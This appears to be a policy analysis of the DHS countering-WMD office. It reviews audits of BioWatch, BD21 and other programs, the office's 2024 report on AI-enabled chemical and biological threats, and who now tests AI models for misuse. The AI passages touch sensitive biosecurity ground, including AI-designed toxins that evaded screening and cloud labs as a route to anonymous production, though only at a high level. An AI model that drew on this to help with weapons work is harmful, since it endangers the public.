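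The office blamed the delay on a government shutdown, a vendor's protest over a contract, and tests that led to more than 100 corrections. Customs officials also blamed requirements to detect threats they considered improbable. The office disagreed, and said the technical basis for those requirements dated from 2015. None of these explanations depends on the merger of DNDO and OHA, though a more stable office might have resolved the disagreement sooner.

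### BioWatch and its replacement

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021) examined how well BioWatch prepared the country for a biological attack, using records from 2018 and 2019 and visits to 17 air samplers in three states. BioWatch could detect only six of the 14 agents that DHS had listed as threats in 2017. DHS had not reassessed the samplers' placement since 2003.

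Some of the audit's other findings are less serious than they sound. The auditors counted 906 samples missed because of power loss, including unplugged machines. If the network had about 600 samplers, the number Sherman gives for 2024, it lost roughly one sample in 400 this way. The auditors also complained that BioWatch covered only 22 of the 50 states, but DHS had deliberately put the samplers in large cities, so the number of states is a poor measure of how many people they protected.

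BioWatch officials attributed a change in exercises directly to the new office. From 2015 to 2018, BioWatch staff ran full-scale exercises with cities, which exposed problems such as laboratories without backup personnel. The office's leaders then told BioWatch to leave these exercises to local coordinators. Officials later told GAO that the office had supported more than 100 exercises and drills in fiscal 2021, but did not say how many were full-scale.

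The office accepted all four recommendations in the Inspector General's report, *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch*, and promised to finish the work by the end of 2021. In April 2024, the federal oversight website still listed the first recommendation, a new risk assessment, as open.

In 2019 the office began a program called Biological Detection for the 21st Century (BD21) to replace BioWatch. It planned to combine air sensors with software that would recognize unusual readings. In *Biodefense*, published in May 2021, GAO auditors compared the program with DHS's purchasing rules and with GAO's guide to judging whether a technology is ready. The office was following the rules, but the sensors could confuse a biological agent with pollen, soil or diesel exhaust.

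Scientists and lawmakers had already raised doubts. In February 2019 the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that several current and former government scientists thought the replacement might be even less useful than BioWatch. The House science committee called for an end to the program that year, citing tests in which the technology detected material simulating a dangerous virus in eight of 168 attempts, according to HSToday.

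GAO made three recommendations on BD21. DHS improved its guidance on judging new technology by May 2022. By March 2024, it had not shown that it was assessing BD21's technologies before major purchasing decisions, and it had not explained how the system's overview of a biological incident would differ from what NBIC already provided, although the same office ran both.

### NBIC and the overall record

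NBIC's main job was coordination, but in 2015 GAO found that few partner agencies took much part in its work. GAO listed repealing the law that established the center as one option. When GAO reviewed NBIC's planning documents again in 2023, it found milestones without clear measures or deadlines. One milestone was to strengthen relationships with other parts of DHS, but the documents gave no specific steps for doing so. DHS promised a better plan by June 2024.

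Sherman counted 13 GAO recommendations on the office's work between 2018 and 2023. By March 2024 DHS had carried out nine, partly carried out one and left three undone. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), agencies across the government had carried out 75 percent of recommendations after four years. DHS had carried out all five of the recommendations on the office that were at least that old, so it did well by this measure, though five is a small sample. Three of the four unfinished recommendations concerned biological defense.

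### Cause or effect

If instability damaged the programs, new problems should have appeared after December 2017, mainly where people left or leaders changed course, and should have eased once the leadership settled. If weak programs caused the instability, the problems should have begun before then, and the people who reorganized or closed the office should have cited them as a reason.

| Program | Problems from before the merger | Problems that appeared after it |
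|---|---|---|
| Securing the Cities | Poor tracking of spending and exercises | Less contact with cities; confusion over funding and training |
| Nuclear gap analysis | None that GAO reported | Stopped by the office's leaders |
| Portal monitors | No single office in charge | Long delays and more nuisance alarms, for disputed reasons |
| BioWatch | Weak technology; no review of locations | Full-scale exercises handed to local coordinators |
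| NBIC | Limited participation by partner agencies | None that is clearly new |

The right-hand column supports the first explanation, especially on gap analysis, exercises and contact with cities. The timing of the recovery also fits, since most of the repairs to Securing the Cities date from 2021, early in Rasicot's long second term. But the merger did not force anyone to stop the gap analysis or the exercises. McDonnell was running DNDO before the merger and might have made some of the same choices without it.

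The second explanation is right that many of the problems are old. Sherman cites a 2011 National Academies report that DHS had deployed BioWatch without enough testing. At a House hearing before the merger, a member quoted former Secretary Tom Ridge as saying that DHS had made "only limited progress" with BioWatch. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Saving Sisyphus* (2021) says the technology was inadequate from the start.

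Problems with managing portal monitors also continued from DNDO to its successor, CWMD. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2013) got DNDO and Customs and Border Protection to agree to name a single office to manage the monitors. The Inspector General's *CBP and CWMD Need to Improve Monitoring and Maintenance* (2022) recommended that Customs and Border Protection and CWMD agree on a plan for maintaining them. That recommendation was still open in May 2024.

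There is much less evidence that the office lost its support because of these failures. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing in the 2021–22 Congress said that BioWatch and BD21 "by all accounts, have not measurably improved" the country's biological defenses. Senators responded with bills to strengthen the office. DHS justified the 2017 merger by citing divided responsibilities and the 2022 split by citing the pandemic.

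The 2026 spending law also does not fit well with the second explanation. Under that explanation, BioWatch should have been among the first programs to lose money, because it had one of the worst audit records in the office. Yet the line that almost certainly pays for it was the largest in the distribution, at $83.7 million, compared with an average BioWatch budget of $76 million a year from 2018 to 2020. A decade of critical audits may have left members of Congress less willing to defend the office, but Congress does not seem to have closed it for that reason.

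Instability probably did some harm to programs that already had serious technical weaknesses, mainly by interrupting planning and contact with cities. The audits contain only weak evidence that the programs' problems caused the instability.

### What a stable office might have done

Auditors could establish that the office missed a deadline or stopped an analysis, but they had no stable version of the office to compare it with. They also tend to look where someone has complained. Members of Congress requested the 2022 GAO audit after the office came last in the workplace rankings, and programs that ran smoothly probably got less attention.

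The decade before the merger is the nearest thing to a comparison. BioWatch stayed in OHA from 2007 to 2017, and DHS still did not find a better detector. DHS ended one upgrade program in 2018 because, GAO reports, the technology did not improve enough on the existing system to justify its cost. DNDO ran Securing the Cities for about as long without properly tracking the money. Stability would probably not have fixed either problem. But DNDO did produce its gap analysis and keep in closer touch with the cities, and a stable office would have had a better chance of continuing both.

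## What the office did on AI and biology, and who does it now

The office's work on artificial intelligence was a smaller and more recent task that was also interrupted. Most of the public evidence concerns a 24-page report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, which the office wrote for President Biden in 2024. About nine months after the office finished the report, President Trump revoked the executive order that had required it.

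### The task and the deadline

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a set of instructions to federal agencies on AI. Under section 4.4, the Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons, particularly biological ones. The Secretary also had to consider how AI could help counter these threats, and then report to the President. The report had to identify the types of AI model that posed a risk and recommend how the government should regulate or oversee their training, release and use.

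DHS gave the job to the office, which already assessed CBRN risks for the department. The deadline was Saturday 27 April 2024. The office finished in late April, and Digital Policy Alert dates the announcement to Monday 29 April. In the six months before the deadline, the office passed its original expiry date and three later ones, and by February it had lost about a tenth of its staff. The threat of closure evidently did not stop it completing a short task that had the President's attention.

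At first DHS published only a fact sheet. In May, Assistant Secretary Mary Ellen Callahan said the President's advisers had recommended releasing the full report. DHS released it on June 21 according to MeriTalk, or June 24 according to Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024).

The work was mainly consultation. The order required DHS to consult outside experts when judging what AI models could do, but not to test models itself. In an interview for FedScoop's *DHS official*, Callahan said her staff had spoken to many academic organizations and think tanks, and to the companies behind "all the major models". The Energy Department, independent model testers and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy also contributed, according to Georgia Tech's *Counter WMD Official Shares How She Prepares for America's Worst Day*.

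The order covered all four kinds of threat, but the office concentrated on chemical and biological ones, for two reasons Callahan gave. Chemical formulas and biological recipes were fairly easy to find on the open internet, where AI companies could collect them as training data, while nuclear research was usually kept on closed or classified networks. The Energy Department was also writing a separate classified report on AI and nuclear threats.

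### What the office found

The office concluded that publicly available AI tools could make it easier to learn how to make and deliver a chemical or biological weapon, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Access to a laboratory was still an obstacle, but the office warned that an attacker might use a "cloud lab", an automated laboratory that runs experiments for remote customers, to make parts of a weapon anonymously.

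Callahan repeated a comparison people were making at the time, that ChatGPT was like having an undergraduate biology student on your shoulder. Some people expected later models to be more like a graduate student. She thought the danger over the next three to five years was that someone would turn a design on a screen into a physical substance, though she expected this to remain hard.

The office also worried that AI tools, combined with weaknesses in the existing rules on biological and chemical security, could make dangerous research results more likely even when nobody intended harm. Some chemical and biological AI models also had high failure rates, produced made-up results or relied on doubtful data, according to Axios' *DHS* (2024). The office expected accuracy to improve, but Axios noted that some AI experts thought certain errors might be built into how the models work.

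The office found that the country had no overall legal framework for AI research and that responsibility for oversight was spread across many agencies. Each AI company tested its models in its own way, and some had no access to people who understood CBRN weapons. Callahan told FedScoop that the companies wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how".

The office also said AI could help trace a chemical or biological agent to its source, monitor compliance with weapons treaties, improve diagnosis and spot signs of an attack before it happened.

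The comparison with an undergraduate was soon out of date. By the summer of 2025, OpenAI had concluded that its models were close to what it calls "high" capability in biology, the level at which they could significantly increase the risk of severe harm. That October, Microsoft researchers described using AI to design digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening software missed, and then patching the gaps. In August 2026, the journal Science published work in which researchers used AI to engineer new viruses that infect bacteria. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), a reprint of a Washington Post article, describes all three.

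The office's judgment about physical obstacles has held up better. Experts told the Post in 2026 that moving from computer to laboratory was still a major hurdle, though companies were trying to automate laboratories.

The report was weaker on models that anyone can download and modify. In GZERO Media's *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*, Callahan said the report had not focused on them because she cared more about what data a model contained than about whether it was open. That view was reasonable if developers could keep dangerous data out of training. In July 2026, OpenAI said its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which are free to download, lacked the safeguards of American ones. Controls that depend on American companies' cooperation have little effect on those models.

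### The recommendations

None of the recommendations was binding. The order had asked for advice on regulating AI models, but Callahan did not want to begin with new rules. She and Secretary Mayorkas thought regulation tended to respond to past problems. She preferred to rely on companies' voluntary commitments and existing laws, such as those on export controls, intellectual property and foreign investment.

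Existing laws can lapse, however. In 2023, Congress let the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards expire, ending a DHS program that set security rules for chemical plants. Callahan later told GZERO Media that it "would be great" to have the standards on the books.

FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* has the fullest account of the recommendations. Several were addressed to the federal government in general, so the table's second column lists the bodies best placed to act. The third column lists the closest later development, which the office did not necessarily cause.

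| Recommendation | Who could act | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Keep data on dangerous sequences out of public databases that AI could train on | Science agencies, publishers, database owners | An October 2024 presidential memorandum sought voluntary publishing standards by April 2025; Trump rescinded it in June 2026 |
| Set standards for testing models, with thresholds for dangerous answers | Federal government, AI companies | The memorandum gave testing guidance to the Commerce Department, which still evaluates models |
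| Tighten oversight of cloud labs | Agencies and laboratories | The memorandum sought screening of cloud-lab orders by June 2025; Trump rescinded it |
| Check who uses high-risk biological and chemical design tools | Companies that supply them | Some AI companies restrict their most capable systems to trusted partners |
| Protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft | AI companies, with federal help | A June 2026 memorandum told the Pentagon, Energy Department and intelligence agencies to help companies |
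| Protect people who report a dangerous result or weakness | Congress or regulators | Unclear |
| Add AI risks to the national biodefense plan and three presidential memoranda | White House | Unclear |
| Share information on AI threats with states and cities, partly through a DHS advisory board on AI | DHS | The order that required the board ended in January 2025 |
| Teach outside testers about CBRN threats, after security checks | Federal government | Unclear |

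Callahan wanted laboratory staff and suppliers to be able to report suspicious requests or an accidental discovery without fear of prosecution. This protection, which the office called a "safe harbor", would probably have needed a change in the law. She accepted that it might require regulation, which made it harder to achieve than most of the other proposals.

DHS told Nextgov in 2024 that the office would pursue the recommendations through existing federal coordination groups and White House efforts. The office also planned to include AI in its own risk assessments and in its equipment planning for other agencies and states. Unlike the coordination work, which depended on White House support, this could have continued under any president, but DHS has published little about how far it got.

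### The October 2024 memorandum

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, often called NSM-25. It covered some of the same subjects as the office's report, including cloud labs, the publication of sensitive data and model testing. The overlap is only weak evidence that the office influenced the memorandum, because the 2023 executive order had called for it six months before the office finished its report.

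The memorandum gave DHS a continuing role in assessing AI models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024) lists two main tasks. DHS, the Energy Department and the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap for classified tests of whether advanced models could help create biological or chemical threats. DHS also had to help judge which tests were feasible, interpret the results and advise other agencies on reducing the risks.

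Under the memorandum, DHS was mainly an expert adviser. The Commerce Department led unclassified testing, including tests for biological risks, and the Energy Department had to provide the facilities for classified biological tests. Lawfare slightly overstated DHS's part when it described DHS as the department responsible for chemical and biological threats.

All the memorandum's biology tasks with deadlines were due after the change of president on 20 January 2025. The first deadlines were in April, and the roadmap was due on 22 May, eight days before the new administration released its plan to dissolve the office. In an annotated copy of the memorandum, an analyst at the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) warned that any deadline after the inauguration would depend on the next administration. DHS had only 88 days under Biden to begin its advisory work.

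Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation ended the order's remaining assignments but did not withdraw the office's report, which was already public. NSM-25 stayed in force until June 2026, so DHS formally kept a part in testing AI models for more than sixteen months after the revocation. That assignment outlasted the office by several weeks. It is unclear whether anyone at DHS did the work in that period.

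The order's revocation also affected separate DHS work on synthetic DNA. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers. Screening an order means checking the sequence and the buyer before shipping. Under the 2023 order, the White House science office had to write a screening framework, and DHS then had 180 days to work out how to test whether suppliers' screening could be evaded. DHS would have reported the results every year. It isn't clear whether DHS completed its testing plan or whether the countering-WMD office was involved.

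Trump ordered a revised version to replace the screening framework by August 2025, but the Post found that it had still not appeared a year later. The delay would have been a problem for a DHS testing program, since suppliers did not know which standard they would have to meet. The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, notes that screening requirements do not bind the whole private market and that the safeguards on the most advanced AI models are mostly voluntary.

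### Using AI to detect threats

The office also used AI itself. Callahan told GZERO Media that it was using AI to refine the algorithms that identify radiological, nuclear, chemical and biological threats on several detection platforms. Its biosurveillance program used AI to look for possible detections and to search written material for signs of a biological threat in the country. In autumn 2024 it was researching a system to help analysts judge how serious a possible biological hazard was, according to Georgia Tech.

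Little public detail exists beyond this. Callahan did not name the systems or give their cost or results, so it is hard to tell which were working tools and which were experiments. The best-documented project is BD21, the planned replacement for BioWatch. GAO doubted its sensors at least as much as its anomaly-detection software.

Using AI to detect a germ is very different from assessing whether an AI model could help someone make one. A detection team needs sensors, samples and health data, and it warns that a germ may already be in the air or in patients. A team assessing misuse needs access to AI models, often before release, and specialists who can recognize a dangerous answer. Its findings can lead a company to add safeguards or delay a release.

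When Congress dismantled the office, the detection work had an obvious destination because it belonged to programs with their own funding, such as NBIC and research on detectors. The work of assessing misuse had no program to move, because it had been an assignment from the President, done by staff who had other regular jobs. None of the 20 lines in the 2026 distribution table mentions AI.

The closest line is CBRN risk assessment, which went to the Office of the Secretary. If the office did build AI into its regular risk assessments, as it told Nextgov it would, the Secretary's policy staff probably inherited that work. They and the new CBRN coordinator would be the natural people for a researcher to ask.

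### Who assesses misuse now

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, is the federal office most clearly responsible for this work. Its mandate covers national security risks from AI, including biological ones, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government. The leading developers let CAISI test their models under voluntary agreements.

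CAISI's position was not secure either. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on AI security and a companion memorandum, NSPM-11. The order gave CAISI's parent agency only a consulting role, and the memorandum did not mention the Commerce Department. Horizon reported that some testing might move to the National Security Agency (NSA), while OpenAI and others in the industry wanted CAISI to keep it. Testing could also move to the Energy Department's laboratories. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said that department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies could evaluate CBRN risks from AI.

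Horizon's guide mentions only one part of DHS, its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Under the June order, CISA helps develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The head of the NSA uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can share these models with the government before release. A specialized biology model with little hacking ability would apparently fall outside that category, even if it were dangerous in other ways.

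The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25, and its public text gives no agency the job of testing models for chemical or biological risks. The Secretary of Homeland Security helps recruit a reserve of outside AI experts and write security practices for government AI systems, but neither task concerns biology. The memorandum promised a classified annex within 90 days, which could assign the testing of models for these risks to DHS or another department.

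AI companies make many of the decisions themselves. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biological safeguards on its most powerful model after researchers complained that these were too strict. Two years earlier, the office had recommended federal thresholds for unacceptable answers. A threshold might not have changed Anthropic's decision, but it would have given outsiders a standard for judging it.

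### S&T's plans for detection

S&T began looking for new detection technology soon after it received the office's research programs. In May 2026 it published a request for information, which the government uses to ask companies what they can offer without committing to buy anything. The Department of Homeland Security (2026) sought technology for biosurveillance, biological detection, anomaly detection and the characterization of biological agents. It cited advances in synthetic biology and the spread of advanced biological skills as reasons to rethink its technology.

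Bordoloi (2026) reported that DHS wanted AI tools that could combine many kinds of data and fit into its staff's existing work. Officials also worried about agents that could damage farming and the food supply. FedScoop connected the request to the World Cup, the country's 250th anniversary and the 2028 Olympics. A request published in May was unlikely to produce a working system before the World Cup began in June, so the Olympics are the more realistic target. Georgetown University and MedStar Health, a hospital group, planned their own center to monitor wastewater, hospital admissions and health reports from the World Cup's host cities.

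In early September 2026, S&T launched the AI-Assisted Algorithmic Biodetection Prize Challenge, a competition for researchers with new AI methods of identifying biological threats. The challenge goes further than a request for information because contestants have to produce something. A prize can also attract people who would never bid for a federal contract. But it usually pays for one result, and S&T would still need a separate program to turn a winning algorithm into equipment that a city could rely on.

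Officials described their larger plans at an event on 22 September. Wilkinson reported that Julie Brewer, S&T's deputy head, said the directorate would be "making large investments in this space" and would hire people in its advanced research agency to lead the work. S&T already tests detectors in the New York subway, where Brewer said one box typically holds about 16 technologies. The directorate was considering Austin, Miami and Seattle as further sites, and planned to work with the Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

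Brewer gave no amount or timetable. Her plans may include the money that the House Appropriations Committee had recommended for next-generation detectors. S&T had also lost more than a fifth of its staff in six months, so new posts might only replace some of the people who had left. The plans are still good evidence that biological detection had support at S&T five months after the office closed. Wilkinson reports that biosurveillance had become one of the directorate's three main priorities.

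S&T had kept its own biological research throughout the office's existence and might have started these projects anyway. But the closure put the office's detector research and S&T's biological research under the same management for the first time since 2017. David Alexander, S&T's senior science adviser, said that no single technology would solve the problem and that S&T would need a mix of sensors and data analysis. If he is right, a single research organization should help, although FEMA still runs the samplers and the Office of the Secretary has NBIC.

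### The White House effort

The White House team that coordinated biosecurity across the government also shrank. The Washington Post reported in August 2026 that the team had as many as 30 people at the end of Biden's term, according to three former officials. After Trump returned, the White House removed the entire staff of its pandemic office and closed a health security unit in the National Security Council. Three former officials said that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. The people who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-time researcher from RAND and two CIA employees with little biosecurity experience.

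By the time the article appeared, the administration was rebuilding. It had revived the pandemic office in the spring as Ebola spread in Africa. OpenAI had recently briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, and Politico had reported a new initiative involving the White House cybersecurity office and a senior health official. The Pentagon was using AI to develop defenses against future pandemics faster. The Post did not name DHS as part of any of these efforts, though DHS may have been among the agencies OpenAI briefed.

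A White House official told the Post that the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing" and that it had been developing policy for more than a year. The official called the Biden-era screening policy inadequate and technically limited, despite the number of people who had worked on it. A large team can write a poor policy, but the administration had missed its own deadline for a better one by a year, and the official did not address the questions about staff.

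The former officials spoke anonymously and may have wanted to defend work they had helped build, but several had served under both presidents, and the closures they described are fairly easy to check. The Council on Strategic Risks, a think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell only slightly in Trump's first year. The loss of White House staff was therefore much sharper than the drop in spending across the government.

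### The change of president and the closure

Trump revoked the 2023 executive order fifteen months before Congress closed the office. The timing suggests that the change of president did more than the closure to interrupt the work on AI misuse. By April 2026 the office had no executive order to carry out, and most of the deadlines in NSM-25 had passed. A permanent office under the same administration would probably have lost direction in the same way.

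The fate of the White House biosecurity team supports this reading. The team had no expiry date in law and had not been through a difficult merger, yet it lost nearly all its staff within months. CAISI's history is partly evidence against it. CAISI also depended heavily on Biden's directives, but it survived the change of president under a new name and kept its work on biological risks. Its agreements with AI companies and its testing staff may have made it more useful to the new administration than the Homeland Security office, which had written one report. CAISI also belonged to a different department with different leaders, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a stable organization.

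The office might have done more if its future had been secure. In the winter of 2023–24, Callahan was trying to stop it from expiring while her staff wrote the report, and in 2025 its head was also running FEMA. Either could have kept the office from building a permanent AI team. This is a guess, because no public document records a plan for such a team.

The work may have continued despite the lack of public evidence. Tests of whether an AI model can help make a biological weapon are often classified, and DHS staff could have kept advising on them without announcing it.

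## What the record means for planning long projects with DHS

The office existed for nearly eight and a half years after the merger, and for a little over seven after Congress wrote it into law. Whether that lifespan is unusual or typical for a federal office matters to anyone planning a long project with DHS, because the office's successors may well last about as long.

### How long federal offices last

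Political scientists long assumed that federal agencies almost never die. *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that most had survived. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) puts the losses in that study at 15 percent, while *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reports 27 deaths among 421 agencies, or 6 percent. The two accounts are probably consistent, since 27 deaths would be 15 percent of the 1923 agencies if there were about 180 of them. If so, the 421 include many agencies founded after 1923.

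Kaufman's method missed any agency that opened and closed between the two years he compared, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1938. He admitted that his sample favored continuity.

Lewis instead followed agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and listed in the government's official manual, leaving out advisory, research and international bodies. Of these 426 agencies, 251 had ended by the end of 1997. His article gives the share as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. The countering-WMD office fits the second description, and its work continued elsewhere, as Lewis found usually happens when an agency ends.

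Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalyzed these data without the agencies meant to be temporary. The median survival time of the remaining 398 was 12 years. That figure seems to count agencies still open in 1997 at their age in that year, so the median full lifespan was probably longer. The yearly risk of closure started low, peaked about five years after an agency's creation and then declined unevenly. To explain this pattern, Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians learn about an agency mostly from rare events such as scandals and failures, and that because closing one is costly and hard to undo, they wait until they have learned enough about it.

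Boin and colleagues studied 63 bodies created in 1933–36, during President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. About 54 percent lasted 12 years or less, while 32 percent lasted at least 50.

By these standards the office's life was fairly short but not unusual, since it ended after the five-year peak and before the 12-year median. Boin and colleagues count a merger as a death, so DNDO died at 12 and OHA at about 10. DHS has therefore closed three offices responsible for these threats in less than nine years, and none of them lasted 13 years.

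The research also gives some support to the view that the expiry date was not the main danger. The 11 New Deal bodies with a sunset clause lasted 22 years on average, against 30 for the others, but Boin and colleagues found no statistically significant effect once they allowed for other factors. With so few cases, they could easily have missed a real effect.

The usual causes of agency termination fit this case less well. Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The office had a statute, and it survived four years under a president of the other party. President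 Trump, who had signed its founding act, then asked Congress to dismantle it. His party controlled both chambers when he signed the act and when he made the request. A planner who watched only for a change of party would have thought the office safer after January 2025.

These base rates are also old. Lewis (2026), in *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System*, describes an administration that oversaw the departure of 200,000 federal workers in eight months, used reorganization to justify some layoffs and claimed the right not to enforce laws it considers unconstitutional. A founding statute may protect an agency less under such a president. The statute still seems to have had some effect here, because the administration asked Congress for permission and waited eleven months to get it.

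### Whether reorganization drives out experts

A project can survive the closure of its office if the people who understand it move with the work. The clearest evidence comes from a harsher reorganization, the Department of Agriculture's 2019 move of two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. About 75 percent of the affected employees refused to go and left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020).

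One of the agencies then published fewer key reports, and the other took longer to process grants. GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) found that staff numbers and output had largely recovered two years after the move, but that most of the staff were new to the agencies.

Employees who moved from the office to FEMA or S&T did not have to change cities, so fewer had a reason to quit when they moved. But the office had already lost nearly a third of its staff in the six months before the law passed. Brookings' *How many people can the federal government lose before it crashes?* (2025) similarly argues that uncertainty about cuts encouraged many skilled workers across the government to take buyouts or retire early. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) found that the 2025 personnel reforms led to lasting declines in federal employment, engagement and job satisfaction.

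Funding lapses may also lead employees to leave. *Employee Turnover Effects of the 2018–2019 United States Federal Government Shutdown* (2025) reports that the shutdown affected departures and that the effect varied across groups of employees.

Morale surveys are a poor guide to who will leave. Cohen, Blake and Goodman (2015), in *Does Turnover Intention Matter?*, compared employees' stated intention to leave with actual departures at 180 federal agencies and found that the two were distinct. The office's dismal rankings gave an outside partner reason to worry, but the partner could not use them to predict whether a particular microbiologist would still be there in a year.

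### A three-year project from May 2024

Suppose a university team had signed a three-year agreement with the office on 1 May 2024, just after the office finished its report on AI. The events around this invented project are real. For the misuse half of the project, the team writes tests of whether an AI model can help a novice make a biological agent, and repeats them on each new generation of models. For the detection half, it trains software to recognize an attack in data from the office's air sensors.

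The office's last certain expiry date had passed by then. The deadlines in the table are the dates its funding ran out, and it is unclear whether its legal authority also depended on them.

| Month of project | Date | Event | Likely effect on the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 September 2024 | Full-year funding ends and a stopgap follows | New spending may have to wait |
| 8 | December 2024 | The stopgap ends and another follows | The same |
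| 9 | 20 January 2025 | Callahan leaves; Trump revokes the 2023 AI order | The misuse tests lose their sponsor and much of their purpose |
| 11 | 14 March 2025 | The stopgap ends and a full-year one follows | Funding continues on old terms |
| 13 | May 2025 | The office's new head also takes over FEMA; the administration proposes closing the office | Decisions slow down and staff look for other jobs |
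| 18 | 1 October 2025 | DHS funding lapses | Many federal staff stop work |
| 19 | 17 November 2025 | The head resigns | Nobody is publicly in charge |
| 22 | 14 February 2026 | DHS funding lapses again | Many federal staff stop work |
| 24 | 30 April 2026 | The closing law passes | The project needs new owners |
| 26 | June 2026 | Trump rescinds the 2024 AI memorandum | DHS loses its formal part in testing models |
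| 29 | 30 September 2026 | One-year funds expire | Work under the Office of the Secretary needs new money |
| 36 | 30 April 2027 | Planned end | |

The law closing the office would have come exactly two years into the project, but the months just before it would probably have been the worst for getting work done. From 1 October 2025 to 30 April 2026, DHS lacked funding on 122 of 212 days. The team could normally have kept spending money the office had already committed, but would have struggled to get data released, a security review finished or a change to the agreement signed.

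It might also have lost its contacts. The office's staff shrank by 39 percent between September 2024 and March 2026. If departures were random, an employee who was there at the start had at most a 61 percent chance of still being there in March 2026, and less if the office hired anyone in between, since more people must then have left. With two contacts, the chance that at least one remained was at most about 85 percent.

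The two halves of the project would have fared differently. The misuse tests lost their presidential mandate in month 9, and when the office closed they had no budget line to move them elsewhere. The policy staff who took over CBRN risk assessment might have adopted the tests but were not required to. Congress had funded the kind of research that included the detection software and assigned it to S&T, which by September 2026 was running a prize competition for much the same thing. The team would still have needed a new understanding with S&T, and probably another with FEMA, which now pays for the air samplers.

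### The arithmetic of repeated deadlines

Planners can estimate the risk in advance by assuming that each deadline has the same independent chance, p, of disruption. The chance of getting through n deadlines undisturbed is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The office faced roughly nine deadlines between December 2023 and its closure. If p were 5 percent, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of getting through all nine undisturbed would be about 63 percent. It would be 83 percent if p were 2 percent, and 39 percent if p were 10 percent.

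The calculation is useful only for showing how a risk that looks negligible on any single date can add up over a long project, and it is misleading as an estimate for this office.

The deadlines were not independent, because much the same members of Congress faced the same choice every few weeks. Having renewed the office in January, they were likely to renew it again in March. If all nine deadlines depended on a single decision with a 5 percent chance of going badly, the project would have had a 95 percent chance of getting through, compared with 63 percent if the deadlines were independent.

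More importantly, the calculation ties the risk to the wrong events. None of the deadlines ended the office, and the warning came in a budget request, on a date that no list of deadlines would have included. The formula also counts all disruptions equally, although a week's delay in signing a form is much less serious than the loss of the project's owner.

Past closures give a better starting point. Carpenter and Lewis recorded 227 endings in about 6,300 agency-years, or 3.6 percent a year, which implies a 10 percent chance of closure over three years. The New Deal bodies ended sooner. If 54 percent ended within 12 years at a steady rate, the three-year chance was about 18 percent. In May 2024, a reasonable planner might therefore have estimated a 10 to 18 percent chance that the office would close before the project ended, or perhaps a higher one because of the office's troubles. That risk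 is high enough to justify a backup plan, but too low to justify refusing most projects.

### The case for avoiding such an office

Some researchers would still refuse to start a long project with DHS. By May 2024 the warning signs were public, including the expired date in the US Code, the departures and the morale rankings. A half-finished project can be worth much less than half of a finished one, so a team with other offers might sensibly take one of them.

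Other federal partners might not have been safer than DHS. *Possible Is Not Plausible* (Arnold and Mauroni, 2026) describes a similar decline at the Pentagon, which closed an advisory committee on weapons of mass destruction in 2019. An annual conference for policy and technical staff lost momentum after a different military command took over the subject in 2018, and organizers cancelled it after 2023. The White House biosecurity team had a far more prestigious position than the DHS office, but it lost nearly all its people in 2025.

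Avoiding an unstable office also makes it less stable. Contractors who chose other projects in late 2023 acted sensibly, but their departure left the office with fewer people to do the work that might have persuaded Congress to keep it.

In the example, the team could have avoided the office for the misuse tests by taking them to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which was still testing models in mid-2026 under its new name. But the detection software needed sensors that DHS had, so a team that refused to deal with the office would have had to build its own sensors or give up that half of the project.

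### The case for relying on programs and people

The opposite view is that it matters little which office runs a program. Congress gave other agencies nearly as much for the office's programs as the office had received the year before. BioWatch predates OHA and has outlasted two of the offices that ran it. On this view, a partner should find a program with a budget and a few competent people, and ignore the reorganizations.

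Much of this argument is sound, and Lewis's research supports it on functions. But he also argues that where an agency sits in government affects its policy, because structure determines who can influence it. BioWatch may keep its samplers under FEMA and still change considerably. The argument is weaker on people, because not all of the office's experts moved with its programs. The Agriculture Department's experience suggests that a program can look healthy again while few of its staff remember why a particular project began.

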